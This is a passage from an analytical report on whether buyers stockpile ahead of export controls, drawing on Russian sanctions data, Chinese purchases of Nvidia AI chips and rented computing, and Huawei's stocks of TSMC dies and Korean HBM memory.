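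The coal study suggests that not every buyer with a motive to stockpile before export controls will do so. A buyer also needs a supplier with goods that aren't promised to others. If other customers have reserved a chipmaker's output under contract, a buyer expecting controls may find nothing to buy at a reasonable price.

Chips also differ from oil because factories can keep making them. An oilfield holds a fixed amount, so selling a barrel today leaves one less to sell later, and the green paradox is entirely about timing. But selling more chips this year to a buyer threatened with controls need not reduce what a factory can sell to others next year.

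### Buying ahead of sanctions

The strongest evidence that buyers don't always stockpile when they expect controls comes from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and their allies imposed most of their trade sanctions within two months and promised more if the war went on. Russian importers therefore had good reason to expect further bans. The sanctioning countries often banned the same products at different times, so a ban by one country was a strong sign that others would follow.

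Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, combined Russian customs records with a list of about 72,000 sanctioned pairs of product and supplying country. For bans after April 2022, they compared imports of the goods due for a ban with other Russian imports, allowing for shocks that hit a whole product or a whole country. Purchases of the goods due for a ban fell by 34 per cent before it took effect, compared with the pre-war period, whereas stockpiling would have raised them. After the ban they were down by 47 per cent. Imports of some goods that governments banned in 2023 had started to decline more than a year earlier.

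The comparison could miss a rush to buy everything from a sanctioning country at once, because the rush would look like a country-wide shock. Such a rush is unlikely here, since imports from the sanctioning countries were falling broadly.

Egorov and colleagues suggest that exporters were winding down relationships they expected to lose. A firm has little reason to train a distributor or negotiate a new contract in a market that may close within months. The threat reduced trade even in goods that the exporting country never banned. The researchers estimate that the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by about $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, roughly a month and a half of its pre-war imports. They attribute two-thirds of that loss to the threat alone.

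Russia may be an extreme case, but *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) used a global database of sanctions and also found that trade tends to fall before governments officially impose them.

Egorov and colleagues found that Russian imports of the same products from friendly countries, such as China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, rose many months before the first ban on those products. Some of this may have been stockpiling through other sellers. The fall in direct trade therefore shows that Western exporters stopped supplying early, but it is weaker evidence of how much Russian buyers wanted.

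Sellers' willingness to sell probably explains much of the contrast with chips. Many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, payment systems stopped working, and several governments closed their airspace. In China, before each new American control on AI chips, Nvidia was still designing chips for the market, and the Chinese firms in CSIS's examples could place large orders. The buyer's calculation matters in that situation because a seller is ready to fill the order. However, CSIS's examples are individual cases with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the firms would have bought anyway.

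### More chips, or the same chips sooner

A common objection to worrying about stockpiles is that early purchases only replace later ones. Whether they do depends on what happens after the warning period. The table below covers Country B for two years after the newspaper story, assuming that no smuggled chips arrive and that importers who double their orders do so for seven months.

| What happens | Chips acquired in two years |
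|---|---|
| No control and no rumour | 240,000 |
| False alarm: importers double their orders, then run down the stock | 240,000 |
| Control binds on the first day | 0 |
| Seven months' notice, importers order as usual | 70,000 |
| Seven months' notice, importers double their orders | 140,000 |

The objection is correct after a false alarm. The importers buy 140,000 chips in seven months, buy nothing for the next seven while they use up the surplus, and then return to normal. The total does not change, but the laboratories use older chips. At the model's rate for fast-ageing chips, a chip loses about a fifth of its value during seven months in storage. Repeated scares can be expensive even if no control follows. In simulations by Alessandria and colleagues, stockpiling against a possible 30 per cent tariff lasting one year reduced importers' yearly profits by about 3 to 7 per cent, and small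 firms lost the most.

If the control takes effect and holds, Country B cannot buy chips later, so its extra orders do not replace later purchases. It ends up with 140,000 more chips than it would have had if the control had taken effect on the first day. Half are the extra chips from doubling its orders, and half are ordinary purchases that continued during the warning period. Officials who worry only about panic buying would therefore overlook half of the chips that Country B gained from the delay.

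Leaky controls fall between these two cases. If Country B could have smuggled in 70,000 chips after the cut-off, its extra orders before the cut-off may mostly have saved it the smugglers' mark-up and the risk of seizure. Advance notice therefore adds most to the total number of chips a buyer gets when the eventual control is strict.

Supply may also be sold out. A factory at full capacity cannot produce 10,000 extra chips a month for Country B, so B's importers must outbid other customers or persuade the seller to make those customers wait. The seller has some reason to agree, because it can still sell to customers elsewhere after the control starts, but not to Country B. World production stays the same, but Country B gets a larger share of it. In a race between two countries, that can matter as much as extra production, because some of the delayed orders may come from the other country.

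If the seller refuses to supply more than usual, a buyer with advance notice still gets only its ordinary deliveries. When a chipmaker reports strong sales to a country threatened with controls, those sales may be old orders arriving on schedule rather than stockpiling.

### Threats that governments hope not to carry out

Some governments announce a control because they want something in return for dropping it. *Economic Sanctions in Flux* (Early and Cilizoglu, 2020) describes why governments threaten sanctions as a newer research question in a field that has mostly asked whether sanctions succeed. If a threat works, the government never imposes the sanction, so a study that counts only imposed sanctions leaves out the successful threats and would make advance notice look purely harmful.

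The threats described above had different results. Western governments held back some sanctions on Russia so that they could escalate if the war continued. The threat did not end the war, but it reduced Russian imports at almost no administrative cost. In the American tariff votes, importers thought the threat so unlikely to be carried out that most built only modest extra stocks.

Stockpiling makes a threat of export controls less effective. If a government gives Country B seven months to change its policy, B's importers can use that time to stockpile chips. With 70,000 chips in store, the laboratories could keep installing chips at the normal rate for seven months after the deadline, so the shortage would begin 14 months after the threat. B's leaders would have less reason to concede before the deadline. If the deadline were one month away, the importers could store only one month's supply,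 and the shortage would begin two months after the threat.

If B's importers expect their government to concede, they will think a cut-off less likely and buy less. If they lowered their estimate of the chance from 50 to 10 per cent, the stock of fast-ageing chips worth holding would fall from about 21 months' supply to between five and six. If the government then refused to concede, it would face the control with smaller reserves than if companies had expected it to stand firm.

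## AI chips and rented computing bought ahead of controls

Chinese technology companies have had several chances since 2022 to buy AI chips, or rent time on them, before an export control took effect. The table gives the warning period and the reported quantity for four episodes.

| Episode | Warning | Reported quantity | Basis for the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, 2022–23 | About four months | Over $9 billion of Nvidia sales to China, including other products | Nvidia's published accounts |
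| H20, early 2025 | Two to three months | 1 to 1.3 million chips ordered, part delivered | Unnamed sources and a think tank |
| Rented chips abroad, November 2026 | Ten months after a vote in Congress, one week after the reported rush | None | Unnamed sources |
| H200, 2026 | No new American ban pending | 600,000 chips in Hong Kong | Two unnamed sources |

### The A800 and H800

When BIS wrote the October 2022 rule, American officials expected it to leave Chinese customers with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design anything better that met the new limits. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces their mistake to tiny electrical fuses in Nvidia's chips, which the company can blow after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia made the A800 by using these fuses to slow the A100's connections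 to other chips. The H800, a version of the newer H100, needed only minor re-engineering.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not change the thresholds until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion. That total includes products with little use in AI, and CSIS could not find precise sales figures for the two chips.

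Much of this buying was probably ordinary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that the H800 was on the market for only about seven months. Press reports of a ban appeared about three months after sales began, when orders for a new chip would probably have been rising anyway. Buyers also used at least some of the chips right away. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, trained its V3 model on H800s.

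The ten-month delay may also have added fewer chips to China's supply than were sold during it, because some buyers would have turned to smugglers if BIS had closed the gap in December 2022. CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese buyers could legally buy chips nearly as good as the originals.

### The H20 rush

Nvidia launched the H20 in the first half of 2024 to comply with the tighter limits. It is weak at training but better suited to inference, the work of running a finished model. Nikkei Asia puts its inference capability at 20 per cent of the H100's, while IFP rates it 20 per cent faster than the H100. These figures may describe different parts of inference. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, which matters most for reading a long prompt, but its memory supplies data quickly, which matters most for writing the answer.

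ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban in 2024, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. In 2025 they asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible. Another source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion and said several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the licence requirement took effect in April.

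IFP put the orders at $16 billion, or about 1.3 million chips, in an article urging the government to block them. Both accounts imply a price of around $12,000 a chip, so they differ on the size of the orders.

The number of chips delivered matters more for capability. If "several billion" means $3 billion to $5 billion, Nvidia shipped between 250,000 and 420,000 chips. If a million chips was a year's supply, the companies would ordinarily have received about 270,000 by early April. The deliveries may therefore have been anywhere from a normal quarter's purchases to about two months' supply more than that. The companies could also have had stocks left from 2024, since IFP estimated that about a million H20s were already in China.

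Nvidia's disclosures support the reports of large orders. On 15 April the company told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer turn into sales because of the new restriction. Nvidia had clearly been preparing to supply many more chips, but it did not reveal who had ordered them or why.

An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that the supplier's Chinese clients were "very calm" and still planned to build more data centres that year. They may have had enough chips in stock, or expected to make up the shortfall with data centres abroad and Huawei's chips.

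### Reserving computing power abroad

A company in China can rent time on an Nvidia chip in Malaysia over the internet, without importing the chip. Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). American export controls did not cover these rentals until November 2026.

Buyers had plenty of warning that the United States might regulate remote access to AI chips. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department do so. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later cited two people who said the department was completing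 the rule.

The reported rush came in November, during a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report published on 12 November, cites three unnamed people who said that Chinese companies feared the scandal would help the bill through the Senate. They said a large cloud provider had discussed securing capacity abroad, some companies had contacted data-centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering similar steps. The sources gave no quantities and described no signed contracts.

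BIS's rule took effect a week after that report. Even a company that had signed a rental contract in time would have been much less sure of keeping its computing than one that had bought chips. Suppose one laboratory installs 10,000 chips of its own in China, and another reserves 10,000 chips abroad for two years. If a control stops both sales and rentals after three months, the owner can still get 240,000 chip-months of computing over the two years, while the renter gets 30,000.

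Unlike chips bought before the controls, rented computing time also can't be saved for use after the cut-off. But a laboratory can run its most important training jobs before then and keep the finished models.

A customer who rents computing power avoids owning chips that will soon be out of date and can start work without building a data centre. A short rental may therefore be better for a company that expects no export controls, or expects controls it can evade.

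Chinese companies can also own chips in data centres abroad, which gives them more secure access than renting but less than owning chips at home. Under BIS guidance from May 2026, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using or servicing such chips.

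The November rule put pressure on companies that rent out chips. It requires a BIS licence to supply chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which Garcia Herrero says is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across connected buildings.

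The 90-day period for data centres with existing Chinese customers ends on about 17 February 2027, after which those without a licence "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs more American chips therefore has a strong reason to drop an unlicensed Chinese customer, even one that has paid in advance. A company that had only reserved space in a data centre with no existing Chinese customers probably would not benefit from the 90 days.

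Suppliers can restrict access without a new law. In early November, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia was requiring cloud partners to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Some of the Chinese companies looking for capacity a few days later may have been replacing access they expected to lose under Nvidia's policy.

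Demand for computing was also rising quickly. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reported that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew by 53 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that its capital spending grew by 60 per cent. A company growing that fast would probably have sought more capacity abroad even without the scandal.

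The same fears affected the grey market, where unofficial dealers sell US-restricted chips in China. Two of the sources told Reuters that traders had begun stockpiling because their customers expected a crackdown on smuggling. These traders were preparing for stricter enforcement of existing rules as well as possible new ones. Unlike companies that rent computing, they would keep any chips that had already reached China before a crackdown.

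### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

The United States banned sales to China of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, until the Trump administration began allowing approved customers to buy it. The January 2026 rule moved such chips to case-by-case review and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. By May, the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

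China's government then held up the imports. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from 6 November published by AsiaOne, cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months, but the government had not approved large-scale imports. The report attributes the lack of approval to concern about depending on American technology. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference.

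Beijing had partly relaxed its position in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that the company had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong could not power the chips that had to stay there. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

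The companies wanted the chips. One of the Reuters sources said that by the end of October, dealers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's restrictions were keeping a large supply away from buyers willing to pay those prices.

Delay reduces the value of that supply. At the rate used earlier for fast-ageing chips, 600,000 chips lose almost a fifth of their value in six months, equivalent to losing about 110,000 new chips. Beijing may think the loss worthwhile if the shortage helps Chinese chipmakers win customers.

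The chips in Hong Kong could still become a useful reserve. If Washington stopped further sales, Beijing could let them into the mainland, and Chinese companies could keep installing H200s. This depends on who owns the chips. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* suggests that Nvidia was still responsible for much of the supply in August. If Nvidia still owns the chips, it may be able to send them elsewhere, and they are not yet a Chinese stockpile.

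The timing of the reports also leaves some doubt about the number. In July, the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). His statement and the November account can both be true if Nvidia moved several hundred thousand chips to Hong Kong in less than four months. Otherwise, either Kessler missed a large stock or the November sources overstated it.

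### Customs data, company accounts and unnamed sources

Customs data could help settle the question about Hong Kong, because customs offices record when goods cross a border, along with their weight and declared value. A jump in imports after July would support the November report. But customs categories often combine many kinds of processor or server, so an analyst may not be able to separate H200s from other products.

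Customs data also miss rented computing. When a Malaysian data centre imports chips for a Chinese customer, the chips appear only as Malaysian imports. Smuggling can distort the data too. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors said the company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that a substantial portion had gone to China. The defendants have not been convicted. If the allegations are true, official trade figures would have placed many of those servers in the wrong country.

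Publicly traded companies must publish accounts and risk legal penalties for misleading investors, so their totals are reliable, but they often combine different items. Readers therefore can't tell from Nvidia's sales to China how many H800s or H20s it sold, and Alibaba's capital spending includes buildings and equipment as well as chips. ByteDance is privately owned, so outsiders know even less about its purchases.

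Nvidia's accounts can also mislead about where its products went, because they record revenue by where customers were billed. On that basis, Singapore provided 18 per cent of revenue in the year to January 2025, but products shipped there made up less than 2 per cent. Sales to China grew over the same year even though China's share of revenue fell from nearly 17 per cent to about 13 per cent, because Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled.

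Usually only people inside the companies can explain what buyers intended or reveal orders that were never delivered. Without unnamed sources, outsiders would know little about the million H20s that Chinese companies requested. But these sources may know only part of the story or have reasons to exaggerate. A seller may want demand to look strong, and someone who wants tighter controls may prefer the highest estimate. Reports that seem independent may also rely on the same person.

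Reported figures for chip purchases may describe different stages, from request to installation. For example, a company may request a million chips, order 700,000, receive 300,000 and install 200,000. A news story could give any of these figures as the size of the company's purchases, but its stockpile is only the 100,000 chips it has received and not installed.

### Fear of controls or ordinary demand

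Buyers' motives for ordering chips before controls affect what a government should expect next time. A shorter warning would reduce orders from buyers who feared a ban, but for those who needed the chips anyway, it would only reduce the time available for normal deliveries.

Purchases of the H20 show how hard it is to distinguish stockpiling from ordinary growth in demand. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the same month that the press reported a possible control on the H20. Demand for AI services in China then rose sharply, and in February Tencent began adding DeepSeek's model to WeChat, its messaging app.

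Suppose the companies wanted their million chips between January and the end of May, and that a million had been a year's supply before the surge. The number left over to stockpile depends on how much their normal needs grew:

| Growth in normal needs | Chips needed in five months | Chips left to stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 417,000 | 583,000 |
| 50% | 625,000 | 375,000 |
| 100% | 833,000 | 167,000 |

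No published data show which row is closest to the truth. American cloud companies had no reason to fear a ban, so their spending offers one comparison. IFP reports that the four largest planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, up 39 per cent from 2024. The Chinese companies wanted chips at 2.4 times their previous rate, which suggests that ordinary growth does not explain the whole request. But DeepSeek's success may have increased demand more in China than in the United States.

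Shortages could also explain the size of the request. IFP says that Nvidia had more willing buyers than chips at the time, and customers who expect to receive only part of an order sometimes ask for more than they need, whether or not they fear a control. The late-May deadline is better evidence of fear, because the companies wanted a full year's supply within months. A Chinese executive quoted by Nikkei Asia said that every major company had been stockpiling H20s, and that the chip was legal and performed well, so "why not?"

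A fall in imports after an export control takes effect is weak evidence of early buying, because imports fall when supply stops, whether or not buyers stockpiled. The tariff studies used such a fall as their sign of early buying. A better test for export controls would compare orders for the threatened chip with orders for one that the same companies could still buy. A general rise in demand should increase orders for both, while fear of the control should mainly increase orders for the threatened chip. Records of uninstalled chips would help even more, but companies rarely publish them.

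A chip purchase made before export controls can look like stockpiling in hindsight, even if the buyer had other reasons for it. By mid-2022, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 A100s, which the United States banned from export to China later that year. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had always wanted as much computing power as possible to study financial markets. High-Flyer may also have worried about controls, but its ordinary business is enough to explain the purchase.

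Ordinary demand had become much larger by late 2026. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that American rules allowed, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Ordinary demand could explain orders of that size even if the companies didn't expect a ban. But they had already seen the United States ban the A800, H800 and H20, all of which were legal when Nvidia launched them.

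## Huawei's stocks of processor dies and memory

Chinese companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips can buy Ascend chips from Huawei. When Huawei began raising production in 2024, Chinese factories could not supply enough of the two main parts, processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Huawei relied on large foreign-made stocks of both. Most of the memory reached China in the months before an export control took effect. The dies came from TSMC, years after an export control should have stopped it from making them for Huawei.

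### How Huawei got its dies

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 legally until the grace period in the May 2020 rule ended that September. Anything Huawei received by then was lawful, including anything it had ordered early because it expected controls. Those purchases can't explain the dies in the Ascend 910B and 910C, which have a later design.

Huawei got the later dies through intermediaries. In a 2026 report, the research group Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a Chinese firm, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. If Epoch AI is right, the purchases broke US rules, because TSMC needed a licence to make these chips for Huawei. The US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China in November 2024, more than four years after the 2020 rule took effect. That is a long enforcement lag, even if the illegal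 supply lasted for only part of it.

CSIS reported that Huawei had obtained over two million of these dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The figures are compatible, since "over two million" is a minimum.

Epoch AI's spending figure is consistent with both estimates. If a wafer cost $10,000, Huawei could buy 50,000 wafers for $500 million. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size (665 square millimetres), or about four million in all. Huawei would have 2.9 million good dies if 72 per cent of them worked, and two million if half did.

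Huawei bought these dies after the control took effect, so a shorter warning period would not have reduced the stock. Stricter checks on TSMC's customers, such as those BIS introduced in 2025, might have reduced it.

### What was inside the Ascend 910C

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify who made the components, announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg reported the findings in October. According to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’*, the dies came from TSMC and the memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, which suggests that Huawei was using parts bought earlier.

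The teardowns are strong evidence of who made the parts in the chips that TechInsights examined, but they can't show how many more parts Huawei had or how it got them. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, so its memory may have reached Huawei through another buyer. Not every Ascend contains a TSMC die, and Patel and colleagues' production figures also include dies from SMIC, China's leading foundry.

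### The rush for memory in 2024

In late July 2024, the press reported that the United States was likely to restrict sales of HBM to China. On 6 August, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling it and had been buying more since early that year, so some of the buying began before the July reports. BIS published the rule on 2 December and gave sellers until 31 December to comply fully.

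Accounts of how much warning buyers had differ because they count from different dates. Buyers had about five months in total between the first reports and the date the HBM control fully took effect. This included about four months before publication and a grace period of about a month in December.

The estimates of how much memory reached China also measure different things:

| HBM stacks | What the figure covers |
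|---|---|
| 7 million | Samsung's shipments to China between 2 and 31 December 2024 |
| 11.4 million | All of Samsung's direct shipments to China |
| 13 million | Shipments from Samsung and all other sources |
| 10.4 million | Huawei's part of the 13 million, if it received 80 per cent |

The first three figures come from Patel and colleagues, and the 80 per cent share is Epoch AI's assumption. The 11.4 million stacks include the 7 million.

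Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers because it had failed to become a supplier to the makers of Western AI chips. Most Chinese companies could still buy HBM legally, but Huawei was more restricted because the 2020 rule covered foreign-made chips destined for it. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's customers passed the memory on to Huawei, which may have broken the 2020 rule even where Samsung's own sales were lawful.

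The grace period mattered far more for memory than it did for the AI chips restricted in 2023. More than half of the 13 million stacks arrived during those 29 days. If Huawei received 80 per cent of Samsung's December shipments and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging, that memory was enough for about 560,000 Ascend 910Cs, equal to roughly 70 per cent of all the Ascends Huawei produced in 2025.

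BIS might not have prevented all of those sales by making the control binding on 2 December. Samsung and its customers had known since the summer that a rule was likely, and they might have moved some shipments forward if they hadn't expected a grace period. The leak probably also helped Samsung have so much memory ready by December, since a factory can't make several million extra stacks in a few weeks.

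How long Huawei's stock of memory would last depends on how fast it makes chips, though some accounts call the stock "a year's worth". Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei used 7.6 million stacks in late 2024 and 2025, so its 10.4 million would have lasted well over a year at that pace. But Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. At that rate, the stock would have lasted about three months.

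### Why the scarcer part sets output

An Ascend 910C contains two dies and eight stacks of HBM. The number of chips that Huawei can make from its stocks is therefore the smaller of two numbers, reduced by the share of chips that fail during packaging:

output = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8) × share that survives packaging

The table uses Epoch AI's assumption that 80 per cent survive, and that a failed package wastes all the parts inside it.

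| Dies | HBM stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Scarcer part | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | 7 million | 1,450,000 | 875,000 | Memory | 700,000 |
| 2.9 million | 11.4 million | 1,450,000 | 1,425,000 | Memory, just | 1,140,000 |
| 2.9 million | 13 million | 1,450,000 | 1,625,000 | Dies | 1,160,000 |
| 2 million | 11.4 million | 1,000,000 | 1,425,000 | Dies | 800,000 |

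With 7 million stacks, Huawei would run out of memory with 1.15 million dies left over. With 11.4 million stacks, only 50,000 dies would remain. Huawei would need 11.6 million stacks, four per die, to use every die. The 910B also needs four stacks for its one die, so making some 910Bs instead would not change which part ran out first.

These totals cover only the existing stocks of dies and memory. SMIC was also making new Ascend dies, but China had no comparable source of new HBM. Memory was therefore likely to become the limit on chip production, even if Huawei began with slightly too few dies to use all its HBM.

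Once memory is the limit, Huawei can finish another 910C with eight more stacks of HBM, while extra dies don't raise output. Chinese officials seem to have understood this. TrendForce relays reports that China asked for looser HBM controls during trade talks in 2025. Patel and colleagues note that the request did not include more access to TSMC or to lithography tools. But negotiators may have left those out because they expected Washington to refuse, so the request is only modest evidence that memory was what China lacked most.

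### The forecast for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, up from 507,000 in 2024. They expected its foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and its TSMC dies by about June 2026, but thought that SMIC would be able to replace the dies.

Huawei would then depend on CXMT, the Chinese memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Huawei could use slower, more common kinds of memory instead of HBM, but Patel and colleagues judged these unsuitable for running leading language models at scale.

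The forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right. The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's shipments that year at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

The forecast of a decline in 2026 was wrong. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that, according to IDC, Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, compared with more than 300,000 a year earlier. That is about twice as many as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support in a full year.

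### Where the extra chips came from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It divides them by the memory they use:

| Source of memory | Chip | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Remaining foreign stock | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

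Half of the total comes from a change in design. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory common in phones. The chip has the same memory capacity as the 910C, but its memory supplies data only half as fast. Huawei intends the chip for reading prompts, where memory speed matters less.

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reports that in September 2025 the company promised to ship the chip in early 2026 with HBM developed in-house. Epoch AI doubts that the memory is HBM because its speed is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the dies to be HBM. Anyone who accepted Huawei's description would conclude that China had solved its HBM problem at the start of 2026.

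The foreign stock also lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used 7.6 million of its 10.4 million HBM stacks, with about 6.1 million going into 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs and the rest lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because Huawei could use smuggled HBM in 2025 and save some of its stock for later.

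The smuggling figures are highly uncertain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the result speculative. Epoch AI's calculation also takes the size of the original stock from SemiAnalysis, so it is not an independent check on that figure.

Excluding the 950PR, Huawei would make 750,000 Ascends in 2026, slightly fewer than its total in 2025. Patel and colleagues were therefore largely right that HBM would limit Huawei, but they wrongly assumed that Huawei would not sell many AI chips without HBM.

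IDC's figures don't show which Ascend models Huawei shipped in the first half of the year, but the 950PR was already in mass production and probably made up many of them. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60 per cent more than in the first.

### CXMT's slow start

That increase depends partly on Chinese HBM, and Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT had delayed its HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, to the second half of 2026. CXMT was also working on the more advanced HBM3E. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company expected to begin limited production within two months.

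Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips worked, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. SK Hynix would therefore get about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many working chips from the same number produced. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* says that CXMT had already begun making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand in 2027. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as production rather than samples. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) says that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without saying who made it.

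Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM therefore looks too high for 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a newly started memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. If CXMT began limited production of HBM3E in November 2026, the first finished chips would arrive around April 2027. CXMT's earlier output and its smaller Chinese rival XMC could have supplied some memory sooner, but probably not enough to reach 240,000.

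### Whether the stock lasted long enough

Huawei's stock of dies kept Ascend production going in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC struggled with low yields and expanded its capacity. Huawei then made the Ascend 950 easier for SMIC to manufacture by reducing each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. A wafer fits about 140 of the smaller dies instead of 80, and each is less likely to contain a defect.

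The stock of memory gave Huawei at least a year, but it did not last until CXMT could take over as supplier. Patel and colleagues estimated that a shortage of HBM was already limiting Huawei's production in 2025, when it had enough dies to make 1,175,000 Ascends instead of 805,000. The shortage was hard to see from outside because shipments were still rising.

The shortage became obvious in the second half of 2026. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that Huawei had no more 910Cs to sell. In September, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cited sources who said that the indicated price of a 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000. High demand alone could explain a sold-out product, but industry colleagues of those sources were paying much more for memory, and other Chinese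 chip designers raised their prices at the same time.

These signs appeared about 20 months after the HBM control took full effect. Smuggling continued after the deadline and lengthened the delay.

By November 2026, a smuggled unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to a broker in Shenzhen who spoke to The Information. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a basic 950DT would cost about $16,000, or two-fifths of the chip's indicated price. Smugglers have to salvage some of the memory from other products, and many stacks break in the process. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules.

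Huawei does not seem to expect Chinese HBM to end the shortage soon. Stan reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. It has also told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which neither company is allowed to sell to China.

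## Chipmaking tools already in China

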